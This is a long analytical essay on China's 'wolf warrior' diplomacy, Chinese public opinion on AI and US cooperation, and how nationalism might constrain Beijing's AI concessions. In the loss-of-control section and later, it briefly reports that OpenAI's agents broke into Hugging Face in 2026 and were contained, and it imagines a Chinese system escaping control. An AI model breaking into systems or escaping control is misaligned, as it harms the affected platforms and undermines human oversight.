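"Wolf warrior" diplomacy is the harsh and often sarcastic way some Chinese diplomats answered foreign critics, mainly between 2019 and 2021. The name comes from two Chinese action films about a patriotic sniper, the second of which became the country's highest-grossing film in 2017. *China's "Wolf Warrior Diplomacy"* (Sullivan and Wang, 2022) limits the term to what officials say and post. That definition excludes trade bans and threats from newspaper editors such as Hu Xijin.

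The "wolf warrior" style pleased many nationalists at home and annoyed the foreigners whom diplomats are supposed to win over. If diplomats adopted it because nationalists demanded it, popular nationalism has at least changed how China talks to other governments.

### What the diplomats said

The best-known wolf warrior is Zhao Lijian. In July 2019, while posted to Pakistan, he traded insults on Twitter with a former American national security adviser. The Foreign Ministry then brought him home and made him a spokesman, and in March 2020 he suggested that the US Army might have brought Covid-19 to Wuhan. Gui Congyou, the ambassador to Sweden, said in November 2019 that "we treat our friends with fine wine, but for our enemies we have shotguns". Sweden's foreign ministry summoned him more than 40 times in two years.

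Wendy Leutert and Nicholas Atkinson estimated that such remarks made up only about 5 per cent of Chinese diplomats' Twitter posts.

The most famous performance took place in Anchorage, Alaska, on 18 March 2021, at the first ministerial meeting between China and the Biden administration. Secretary of State Antony Blinken opened by listing Chinese actions that worried the administration. Yang Jiechi, China's most senior diplomat, replied for about 16 minutes in front of the cameras, criticising American democracy and human rights and saying that Chinese people "won't swallow this".

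CNN's *China has unleashed the nationalist genie* (2021) reports that T-shirts bearing Yang's phrases were on sale within hours. Reuters' *Sellers of T-shirts, phone cases make most of China's diplomatic riposte* reports that hundreds of people bought the shirts on the shopping site Taobao, for 30 to 60 yuan each. The Global Times publicised the goods and described support for the diplomats as overwhelming. Hundreds of buyers is a small number in a country of 1.4 billion, so the goods are better evidence of what sellers and state media expected to be popular than of how many people cared.

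The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account of the meeting, *Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi Hold China-U.S. High-level Strategic Dialogue* (2021), calls the talks "candid" and "constructive". Yang evidently kept much of the hostility for the televised part.

### Who they were trying to impress

*China's Wolfpack* (Martin 2021), an extract from *China's Civilian Army*, argues that the diplomats were mainly protecting their careers. Zhou Enlai, who founded the diplomatic corps in 1949, told its members to behave like the army in civilian clothes. They still have to meet foreigners in pairs, and each is expected to report on the other. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has punished more than 1.5 million officials and treats political disloyalty as a form of corruption. Diplomats have had to go through self-criticism sessions and inspections that test their loyalty. An ambitious diplomat therefore has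 good reason to sound as assertive as Xi, and Zhao's promotion suggested that this worked.

Martin's best example took place in private. At a regional summit in Papua New Guinea in November 2018, four Chinese diplomats pushed their way into the foreign minister's office to demand changes to the joint statement, and security guards had to ask them to leave. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied that this had happened, so the diplomats cannot have been performing for the public at home, but they may well have worried about what their superiors would say if the wording stayed. Martin notes that many Chinese people associated diplomacy with the Qing envoys who had signed away rights and territory, so diplomats also feared looking weak to the public.

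Sullivan and Wang accept that pressure came from above but think online nationalists added to it. They trace two of Zhao's most provocative posts to Weibo. On 23 November 2020, after allegations that Australian troops had murdered Afghan civilians, an illustrator named Fu Yu posted a picture of an Australian soldier holding a bloody knife to a child's throat. Zhao posted it on Twitter six days later. Australia's prime minister demanded an apology, Fu mocked him, and Chinese users made more pictures, some of which Zhao shared.

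The following April, another Weibo user reworked Hokusai's print of a great wave to show contaminated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. Zhao posted that picture too, six days later. When Japan's foreign minister asked him to delete it, he pinned it to the top of his page.

Nationalists clearly gave Zhao material, and probably encouragement, but it is harder to show that they gave him orders. Sullivan and Wang suggest that he may have spent the six days getting permission, although he may simply not have seen the pictures sooner. Their third case points to control from above. During the boycott over Xinjiang cotton, Fu drew slaves in American cotton fields, but the issue was too sensitive to leave to amateurs, so *People's Daily* led the campaign and Zhao kept to standard official language.

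Jost (2024) argues in *Have China's Wolf Warriors Gone Extinct?* that the diplomats were mainly trying to silence foreign critics. In the late 2010s foreign governments condemned the internment camps in Xinjiang and the crackdown in Hong Kong, and the pandemic brought more criticism of how the party governs. The party saw this criticism as a threat to its rule. In 2019 Xi reportedly ordered diplomats to show a "fighting spirit".

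Jost's account overlaps with Martin's, since in both the diplomats are doing what Xi wants. Jost puts more weight on why Xi wanted it, and thinks Xi gave an instruction, whereas Martin describes officials anxiously following his lead. Jost rejects the idea that public demand caused the change, because nationalism had been strong for decades and there is little sign that it rose enough at the time to explain a sudden shift.

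### Dating the change in tone

Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, examined 34,607 answers that Foreign Ministry spokespeople gave at press conferences between 1997 and 2023. They scored each answer with a dictionary of positive and negative words, then looked for months when the average score for answers about developed countries changed abruptly. The table lists the recent changes alongside other events.

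| Date | Tone towards developed countries | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | | Qi Yu, a party personnel official with no diplomatic experience, becomes the ministry's party secretary |
| June 2019 | | Mass protests begin in Hong Kong |
| July 2019 | Hardens | |
| September 2019 to January 2020 | | Party inspectors examine the ministry and find that it has not properly carried out Xi's ideas |
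| Early 2020 | Hardens further | Covid-19 spreads |
| May 2021 | | Xi calls for a more "lovable" image of China |
| August 2022 | | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan |
| September 2022 | Softens slightly | |
| January 2023 | | The ministry moves Zhao to another job |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the party's intervention in the ministry was probably the main cause, though they do not claim to have proved it. The timing also fits Jost's argument, because foreign criticism over Hong Kong and Covid-19 grew in the same months. A word count can also mislead, because an answer full of words about disease may get a low score even if the spokesperson is being polite. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a measure designed to detect assertive language and found similar dates.

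Their data count against the home-audience explanation in two ways. The tone towards developed countries had turned about as negative once before, around 1999 and 2000. Few Chinese people were online then, and Weibo did not exist, so spokespeople did not need an online audience to sound hostile. (The ministry's records for those years are thin, and the embassy bombing had given officials plenty to be hostile about.)

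The choice of targets also fits poorly with the idea that spokespeople were trying to please nationalists. From 2020 to 2022, answers mentioning the United States had an average tone score of 0.047, compared with 0.070 for Japan and 0.089 for Africa, with higher scores being friendlier. Chinese people probably already disliked Japan more than the United States, as they have in surveys since 2023, so spokespeople trying to please nationalists would have had good reason to be at least as rude about Japan. The gap makes more sense if they were responding to whoever criticised the party most.

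### How foreigners reacted

The style was bad at persuading foreigners. In 2020 the political scientists Daniel Mattingly and James Sundquist showed people in India real Twitter posts by Chinese diplomats. One group read five friendly posts, including some about Chinese donations to the Indian Red Cross. Another read five attacks on the United States, two of them by Zhao. A third group read posts about entertainment, as a baseline. All three groups answered questions about China's government, people and handling of Covid-19, and about India's policy towards China.

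Mattingly and Sundquist surveyed 2,319 people in early May. In mid-June, Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan Valley, and at least 20 Indian soldiers died. About two days after the news broke, the researchers began surveying another 2,358 people.

| | Before the clash | After the clash |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly posts** | Views of China improve slightly | Views of China improve by about as much |
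| **Attacks on the United States** | No clear effect | Views of the Chinese people worsen, and views of Americans improve |

Most of the improvements were about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the baseline group to about the 54th percentile. This is a small effect, but it took only five posts. The backlash after the clash is less certain, because the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The participants also read English and were mostly under 40, so they resembled India's Twitter users more than its general population.

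The hostile posts in the experiment attacked the United States, so the results show how bystanders react, not targets. Jost cites experiments by Weifang Xu in which defamatory Chinese messages made Americans more supportive of hard-line policies towards China. Waseda University's *Impact of China’s “Wolf Warrior Diplomacy” on Public Opinion in East Asia* (2026) reports that such messages also made people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan less favourable to China, especially in South Korea.

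Diplomats who put foreigners off were not necessarily speaking to people at home. Sullivan and Wang come close to concluding that they were when they say that winning over Western publics was never the goal. But officials can misjudge what works. They may also have hoped to frighten critics into silence, which does not require anyone to like China. None of these experiments measured whether companies or small governments became more careful about what they said.

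### What happened when the tone softened

The softening is a better test. If nationalists at home had forced the style on Beijing, abandoning it should have cost the leadership something.

Some officials had disliked the style all along. Yuan Nansheng, a former consul general in San Francisco, warned in September 2020 that Chinese diplomacy needed to be "stronger, not just tougher". The Diplomat's *Is China Putting Wolf Warriors on a Leash* (2022) describes public remarks by Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, as a sign of similar unease.

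Jost dates the retreat to 2021, when he thinks foreign criticism eased under Biden and China wanted better relations to help its slowing economy. Samuel Brazys, Alexander Dukalskis and Stefan Müller found that diplomats' tweets in developed countries became slightly milder after Xi's remarks that May. But spokespeople in Beijing did not soften their tone until September 2022, when Biden had been president for 20 months. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also dates the change to that month, when Xi resumed foreign travel shortly before a party congress.

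The gap of more than a year gives some support to the view that the tone is meant for a home audience. China blocks Twitter, while its media constantly quote the spokespeople, so the ministry may have been more willing to soften its tone on Twitter, where fewer Chinese people would notice. The evidence is thin, because the change on Twitter was small and the two studies measured tone differently.

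The foreign ministry softened its tone in September 2022, a month after Weibo users called the government cowardly for letting Pelosi land in Taiwan. That timing is strange if Beijing was afraid of nationalists, because a ministry that took its tone from them would have become harsher.

Zhao's move came four months after the tone softened, so it cannot have started the change. It was also not an obvious punishment. He went from deputy head of the ministry's information department to deputy head of its department for borders and maritime affairs, which took him away from the cameras without lowering his rank. Hua Chunying, another combative spokesperson, became a vice-minister in 2024. Scobell and Li (2026), in *Where Did China’s ‘Wolf Warrior Diplomacy’ Come From*, also look for clues in Qin Gang's removal as foreign minister in July 2023, but Beijing never explained it, and the tone had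 already been milder for ten months.

To measure directly how much the ministry's softer tone hurt its standing with nationalists, we would need to know what they thought of it before and after the change. The indirect evidence suggests that the damage was tolerable. The milder tone lasted at least until the end of 2023, when Lim and colleagues' data stop, although spokespeople could have gone back to insults at any time. The softening was also modest. The tone remained harsher than it had been before July 2019, so nationalists still had plenty to like.

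They may also have been responding to a change in official signals. State media decide which remarks to celebrate, and people have no reason to complain about a diplomat who says nothing memorable. Officials can also revive old lines when they want to. What's on Weibo's *China Reacts* (2025) describes how official media brought back Yang's Anchorage remarks during the tariff war of April 2025, four years after they were printed on T-shirts.

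If this is right, the home audience could have encouraged the style without being able to enforce it. Since Chinese people approve of bluster, a sharp remark probably earns a diplomat some popularity, but losing that popularity is much less serious than being punished for speaking mildly. Beijing gave up only its harsh tone in 2022, though, and nationalists who tolerated that might react differently to a concession on something they cared about.

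Beijing is now harshest towards Japan, the country its citizens like least. Its differing treatment of Washington and Tokyo since late 2025 looks at first like evidence that public opinion matters. In November 2025, Xue Jian, China's consul general in Osaka, responded to Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan with a post about cutting off a "dirty neck", which soon disappeared. A year later, Xi greeted Trump at the airport while still demanding that Takaichi retract her remarks.

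In 2020, spokespeople were harsher about the United States than about Japan. There are no comparable scores for 2026, but Beijing seems to have shifted its main target from the United States to Japan, while the public disliked Japan more throughout. Takaichi's remarks and the trade truce with Trump explain that shift better than public opinion does.

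## What Chinese people say about AI risk and cooperation with the United States

People in China are unusually optimistic about AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, and that only Nigerians were more positive than the Chinese.

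The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The Chinese start-up DeepSeek became famous only at the end of that period, so pride in its models cannot explain much of the optimism. Later figures show a similar gap. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans.

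Censorship may explain some of this. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. But 74 per cent of Nigerians and 61 per cent of Egyptians, whose media Chinese censors do not control, also thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Jobs, fraud and privacy

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Chinese results from a 47-country survey, reports that 67 per cent of Chinese respondents were at least moderately concerned about harm from AI, though this was the lowest figure of any country. Seventy per cent were unsure whether they could trust online content because AI might have produced it, and 86 per cent wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation.

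Job loss was the top concern, or tied for first, in China and only four other countries. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of adult internet users in China thought AI might replace their jobs, roughly the same share as in the United States. The two publics therefore differ much less in their fear for their jobs than in their general opinion of AI.

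Asterisk's explanation is that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and people who fear being left behind may take up a new technology as eagerly as people who like it. Pollsters can't easily tell the two groups apart by asking whether AI is beneficial.

In a KPMG survey, 63 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI needed regulation, slightly below the average of 70 per cent. But 69 per cent thought that existing laws and safeguards were sufficient, compared with 43 per cent across all countries. These results suggest that few Chinese people are waiting for their government to negotiate new limits, though they do not show whether people would object if it did.

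### Loss of control

Concern about jobs or fraud does not reliably indicate concern about AI systems that humans can no longer control. KPMG asked about 13 risks, including cyberattacks, system failure and harmful use, but not about loss of control.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked about AI risk more directly. In April 2024 they surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, whose graduates often go on to influential jobs. Only 17 per cent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent disagreed. Yet half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. So at least three in ten expected AI to surpass people without seeing it as a threat to them.

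Students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics as a possible cause of human extinction. Among the risks of AI itself, they ranked surveillance and loss of privacy first. But the risk to human existence received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, so a minority took it seriously.

These students are not typical of the country, and they answered more than two years before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Their views may have changed since.

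### Pauses, limits and cooperation

No published poll of a national sample seems to include a question on whether China should accept limits on its AI in a deal with the United States. The closest questions come from Corvino and Li, from the China Pulse survey in The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, and from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences in several countries.

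| Question or statement | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would you support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI? | 1,028 elite students, April 2024 | 35% for, 43% against |
| "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States" | The same students | 26% agree, 61% disagree |
| Do the two countries have common interests in technological innovation? | 2,506 adults, October 2025 to January 2026 | 68% yes |
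| Should AI regulation be national or international? | Chinese respondents in the 2026 study | They prefer national |

The students' answer on cooperation looks the most promising for a negotiator. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, and these students had to disagree with one to show that they thought cooperation necessary. But some may have disagreed because they thought AI would be unsafe whatever the two governments did. Corvino and Li also note that the answer matched Beijing's position, and that students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. Even students who sincerely believed in cooperation might have expected Washington to make the concessions.

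A pause was less popular in China than in the United States, where nearly 60 per cent supported one in YouGov polls in 2023. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, got similar results to Corvino and Li. In its survey, 27 per cent supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 per cent supported a pause on all large models. If those were separate answers, about a third wanted some kind of pause. In the same survey, 91 per cent wanted mandatory rules on ethics and safety for large models used in social services. Chinese respondents seem much more willing to accept rules on how companies use AI than a halt in building it.

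The China Pulse question is too broad to reveal much about views on AI safety, since "technological innovation" could mean electric cars or new medicines. But the responses do show that distrust of the United States need not rule out support for cooperation, since 73 per cent of respondents in the same survey called the United States a threat to China's national security.

KPMG found that at least 60 per cent of people in every country surveyed, including China, supported international laws on AI. This may be consistent with the preference for national regulation, because KPMG let respondents approve of several kinds of regulator at once. Many people may support international law but still prefer their own government when they have to choose. Neither study asked about a deal between Beijing and Washington, which would be a third arrangement.

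We therefore cannot say what share of the Chinese public would accept, for example, a cap on computing power or inspections of data centres. We cannot infer it from enthusiasm for AI, because an enthusiast might want the government to make the technology safer. We also cannot infer it from dislike of the United States, because people often want agreements with countries they distrust.

### Pride, ridicule and chips

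Online talk about AI is more often about who is winning than about safety. When DeepSeek's R1 model matched some of the best American systems in January 2025, Feng Ji, who produced the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote on Weibo that it might change the nation's fortunes. State media now use the company's prices to make a similar point. Global Times (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $3.96 for the same amount of generated text that cost $20 from Anthropic, an American competitor.

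Chinese users resent American controls on advanced chips, but they have also enjoyed seeing them fail. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, was visiting China. Users made mock advertisements that presented Raimondo, whose department enforced the controls, as Huawei's brand ambassador. Their resentment does not necessarily extend to the American companies that make the chips. Fans mobbed Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in Beijing in July 2025. However, he was lobbying Washington to let him sell to China.

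The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) describes a spoof news report about the boom that circulated on WeChat after the American midterm elections in November 2026. In it, the Democrats announced a crackdown on AI companies in the language of the Chinese Communist Party, declaring that data centres were "for computing, not speculation", an echo of Xi's line about houses. A mock propaganda poster accused Trump and a "Gang of Four" technology executives of creating a "Great AI Bubble".

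These jokes are partly about China. Readers have to recognise Xi's slogans and Mao's failed campaigns to find them funny. China has also built too many data centres, leaving more than 60 per cent of its computing capacity idle in 2025. Someone who shares the spoof may be proud of China, tired of official jargon or just amused. Some of the satire also appeared on X, which China blocks, so the people who read it there may not be typical of Chinese internet users.

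The satire is weak evidence of whether Chinese people support limits on AI. People who expect the American AI boom to collapse soon may see no reason for China to concede anything, but they may also care less about a race they expect the United States to lose.

### What officials were saying in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day. The day after that, a Foreign Ministry spokesman who was asked about the essay condemned "fearmongering".

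Beijing was about to hold talks on AI at the time. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) says that Xi and Trump had agreed in May to start a dialogue between their governments. After their September summit, both sides confirmed they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump had just renamed AI "super intelligence", and China's Foreign Ministry politely accepted the wording on 26 September, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*.

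The attacks on Amodei are consistent with the courtesy to Trump. The Global Times objected to what it saw as an attempt to contain China, and the Foreign Ministry said that fearmongering would disrupt global cooperation on AI, which Beijing claims to want. Trump was also attacking calls for a slowdown that week, so Beijing could reject Amodei's proposal without offending the government it was about to negotiate with.

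Chinese officials also warned about AI. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political system and infrastructure. He was mainly worried about foreigners using AI against China, whereas an agreement on loss of control would depend more on both governments fearing the technology itself. Xi has come closer to expressing that fear by saying that AI must develop under human control.

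An article from Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the annual security survey, used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for more communication between Beijing and Washington. It also stressed that an open Chinese model had helped to contain the OpenAI agents. This made it easier for patriotic readers to support working with the Americans and still feel proud of China.

By November the Global Times was quoting foreign visitors to a Chinese internet conference on the benefits of working together. Washington had just ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computers. The newspaper mentioned the order in an article mostly about cooperation, though it could have written an angry story about it. The article also reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks.

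Someone who followed these messages would have heard that AI is dangerous in American hands, that Western calls for a slowdown are attempts to hold China back, and that talks with Washington are sensible. If people take their views on AI from officials, we would expect them to prefer talks to a slowdown. The students already had that preference in 2024, so the messages of September 2026 did not create it, though earlier ones may have.

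It is unclear how many Weibo users noticed the AI channel. Silence would be hard to interpret in any case, because users might approve of the talks, find them dull or have had their complaints deleted. Figures on deleted posts, like those Cairns and Carlson collected in 2012, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why opinion on AI may be easier to lead

People often answer survey questions about subjects they have hardly considered. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides on obscure issues from one interview to the next, almost as if they were answering at random. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, and that they get most of these from politicians and the media.

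State media could shift opinion more on AI than on Japan if people have thought less about AI. Suppose someone has 20 thoughts about Japan, 16 hostile and four friendly. If state media add four friendly ones, the friendly share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If the same person has only two thoughts about AI talks with Washington, one for and one against, four friendly additions would raise the friendly share from 50 to 83 per cent.

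Chinese people learn about Taiwan and Japan from primary school onwards, but few had reason to think about AI agreements before 2026. They also trust the institutions likely to tell them about such agreements. More than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents told KPMG they had at least moderate confidence in large technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, and most had the same confidence in their government. Even long-held views of the United States shifted in the CISS experiment after people read a single news report.

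Opinion on everyday AI is probably firmer, because people can base it on their own experience, which makes it harder for the press to change. Sixty-two per cent of Chinese respondents told KPMG that they had experienced inaccurate results from AI, and some workers have lost jobs to automation. But few people have personal experience of an AI system escaping human control or of inspectors visiting a data centre.

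The main objection is that people can judge a new subject by an old grievance. Tsinghua CISS's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* found that respondents already believed the United States was trying to contain China's development. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* found that people expect equal treatment from Washington and are ready to make sacrifices for it. If Washington demanded inspections of Chinese data centres but refused them at home, people with no opinion about inspections would still object to the unequal treatment. Chip controls invite the same reaction. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

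A survey experiment could test how much official cues matter. Researchers would show some respondents a *People's Daily* article in favour of AI limits, others an article against them, and the rest no article. They would then repeat the experiment with a compromise over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. If the articles changed opinion on AI no more than opinion on the islands, that would count against the idea that Beijing can easily lead the public on AI. It would also count against the idea if users kept attacking an agreement as a sell-out after state media had praised it for several weeks.

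## How far nationalist opinion would bind Beijing on AI concessions

Beijing has so far agreed to little on AI that would anger nationalists. It reached three understandings with Washington between November 2024 and November 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, none obliges China to give up chips, stop training models or let foreigners into data centres, so evidence about harder concessions has to come from other disputes.

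### What Beijing has accepted

In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). An American arms control official had publicly invited China to make this commitment six months earlier. Even so, there seems to have been no outcry on Chinese platforms, and Beijing has not disputed the American account. But China probably gave up very little, since there was no sign that it had planned to let a computer launch its missiles.

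In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their separately published texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match in substance, although the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

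China's Commerce Ministry said China and the United States had held a first session of their AI dialogue during that month's trade talks and would meet again before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later reported that both governments had confirmed the meeting for 27 November. By 4 December, neither appeared to have said whether it took place. If it was delayed, nationalist opinion is an unlikely reason, because Chinese officials had been praising the dialogue in public for two months.

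The third understanding is the least certain. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi said AI must always remain "under human control" and does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement.

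Bessent may have made a general remark sound more specific than it was, or Xi may have agreed to the pledge and left it out of the Chinese account, perhaps because the army had not settled what it meant. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the whole operation, and neither government has answered. Fear of nationalists is a less likely explanation for the omission, since state media could easily have presented a pledge binding both armies as a Chinese contribution to peace.

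Beijing also kept talking after an American move it resented. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump three days later.

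On 24 November China announced that it would suspend its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for another two months. Semiconductor and weapons makers need these materials, so letting the ban resume would have been an easy way to hit back. Beijing chose not to, which is better evidence than the airport welcome that the chip rules did not force Xi to retaliate. The gesture was limited, though. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that China's general licensing rules and its ban on sales to American military users remain in force.

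It is also unclear how many Chinese people wanted retaliation. Ng reports that a video of Trump pulling back his limousine's curtain to look at the night sky trended on Chinese social media during the visit. Some users took it as a sign that he felt safe in China.

### What makes a concession costly at home

Earlier disputes suggest five conditions that make a concession politically risky for Beijing. The most important is that the public knows about the concession, because people cannot object to a deal they have not heard of. China gave up most of its territorial claim against Tajikistan without trouble, whereas internet users accused the government of selling out over the 2008 gas agreement with Japan.

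A rough calculation shows how much the visibility of an AI agreement matters. In Li and Chen's survey, about 2 per cent of respondents said they would protest if they were dissatisfied with foreign policy. Suppose 40 per cent of those who hear about an agreement dislike it. If 5 per cent of ten million adults hear about it, 200,000 will dislike it and 4,000 would say they would protest. If 60 per cent hear about it, 48,000 would say they would protest.

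People care more about an issue when it is linked to territory or historical grievance. The worst nationalist outbursts have concerned Taiwan and Japan. AI has no such link, but a careless negotiator could create one, for example by asking Beijing to limit the AI it would use in a war over Taiwan, or by proposing Japanese inspectors.

Nationalist opinion also constrains Beijing more when it has made an explicit vow. In the survey experiments, people punished a government for abandoning a specific threat but not for bluster. Beijing does not appear to have vowed never to accept limits or inspections on AI. On 4 December a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned American chip controls as a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The phrase is harsh, but it doesn't commit Beijing to refusing anything.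 Officials would also have to watch commentators, since Hu Xijin's threat in 2022 raised expectations that the government had never endorsed.

A concession can be harder for the Chinese public to accept when the United States has demanded it. Quek and Johnston found that Chinese respondents approved less of a leader who backed down under American military threats. An ultimatum over chips or tariffs might have a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this. The nuclear pledge of 2024 suggests that a polite public request does little to make a concession harder to accept.

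The last condition is a lack of reciprocity. When Beijing released the crew in 2001, it could call the American letter of regret an apology. Polls show Chinese people expect Washington to treat China as an equal, and officials evidently know this. In Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman describes the AI dialogue as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

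These conditions come from disputes over islands and trade and from a hypothetical war, and no study has measured how they combine. Analysts can use them to rank possible AI concessions by how much trouble each would cause, but not to predict how many people would object.

### Four possible concessions

The tables show how these conditions apply to four concessions. A verified compute limit would cap the computing power each country could use to train AI, and inspectors would count chips and check records. Neither government appears to have proposed one.

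| Concession | Would the public notice? | Link to territory or grievance | Earlier vow | American demand | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (agreed in September 2026) | A little | No | None known | No, both announced it | Yes |
| Shared testing methods (under discussion) | Hardly | No | None known | A mild suggestion | Probably |
| Mutual pledge on military AI (reported by Bessent) | Somewhat | Possibly Taiwan | None known | Unclear | Yes |
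| Verified compute limit with foreign inspectors (**hypothetical**) | Very likely | Yes, memories of foreign intrusion | None known, but Beijing condemns chip controls | Probably | Possible on paper, difficult in practice |

| Concession | If popular anger constrains Beijing | If the party steers the anger | If Beijing uses anger as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Accepts, because few people care | Accepts, and state media praise it | Accepts, and stifles complaints to show goodwill |
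| Shared testing methods | Accepts, but keeps the details quiet | Accepts if the leaders find it useful | Accepts, with little reason to allow or stifle anger |
| Mutual pledge on military AI | Accepts only vague wording that avoids Taiwan | Accepts whatever wording the leaders want | Accepts, tolerating complaints only to get better terms |
| Verified compute limit with foreign inspectors (**hypothetical**) | Refuses, or signs and does not carry it out | Accepts if the leaders want it, after a campaign to calm the public | Allows anger early to win better terms, then stifles it before signing |

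On all three views, Beijing could accept the first three concessions in some form, so its agreement to the incident channel is not evidence for one view over another.

Beijing seems comfortable discussing the channel in front of a domestic audience. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, published an agenda for the November talks on Weibo, titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposes that the two governments decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do when one fails to report. Officials who feared a backlash would be unlikely to let the state broadcaster recommend new obligations for China on the platform where nationalists gather.

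Beijing could easily agree to a channel with Washington for reporting AI incidents but find it difficult to use if a Chinese model caused one. A leader who had to tell Washington that a Chinese system had escaped control might worry about how it would look if the news leaked. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

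Shared testing is less likely to attract attention. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later Gilad Abiri argued on the Chinese business news site Caixin that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. The subject is evidently not taboo, but nationalist commentators who earn money from outrage could claim that China was handing its test results to the Americans.

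The military pledge is riskier because of Taiwan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. Some nationalists might object to anything that seemed to slow the army down in a war. Beijing can avoid most of these objections by keeping the wording vague, as it did in Shenzhen, and by pointing out that the pledge covers American forces too.

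### Inspectors in Chinese data centres

Nationalists could easily present foreign inspectors as a humiliation. Foreigners ran China's maritime customs service from the 1850s until the 1940s, and its head was called the Inspector General. Online users would need little help from state media to make the comparison.

The limit itself could cause as much anger as the inspectors. If the United States has ten units of computing power and China has two, a freeze on both would preserve the fivefold American lead for as long as the agreement lasts. A common cap of ten would let China catch up without requiring the United States to reduce anything. A common cap of five would make the United States shut down half of its capacity while letting China more than double its own. All three arrangements apply the same rule to both countries, but a Chinese nationalist would call the freeze containment, and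 an American president could hardly accept the cap of five.

Chinese officials have told the public for years that Washington limits Chinese computing power to hold the country back. If Beijing agreed to a limit, it would also be contradicting that message and would have to explain why.

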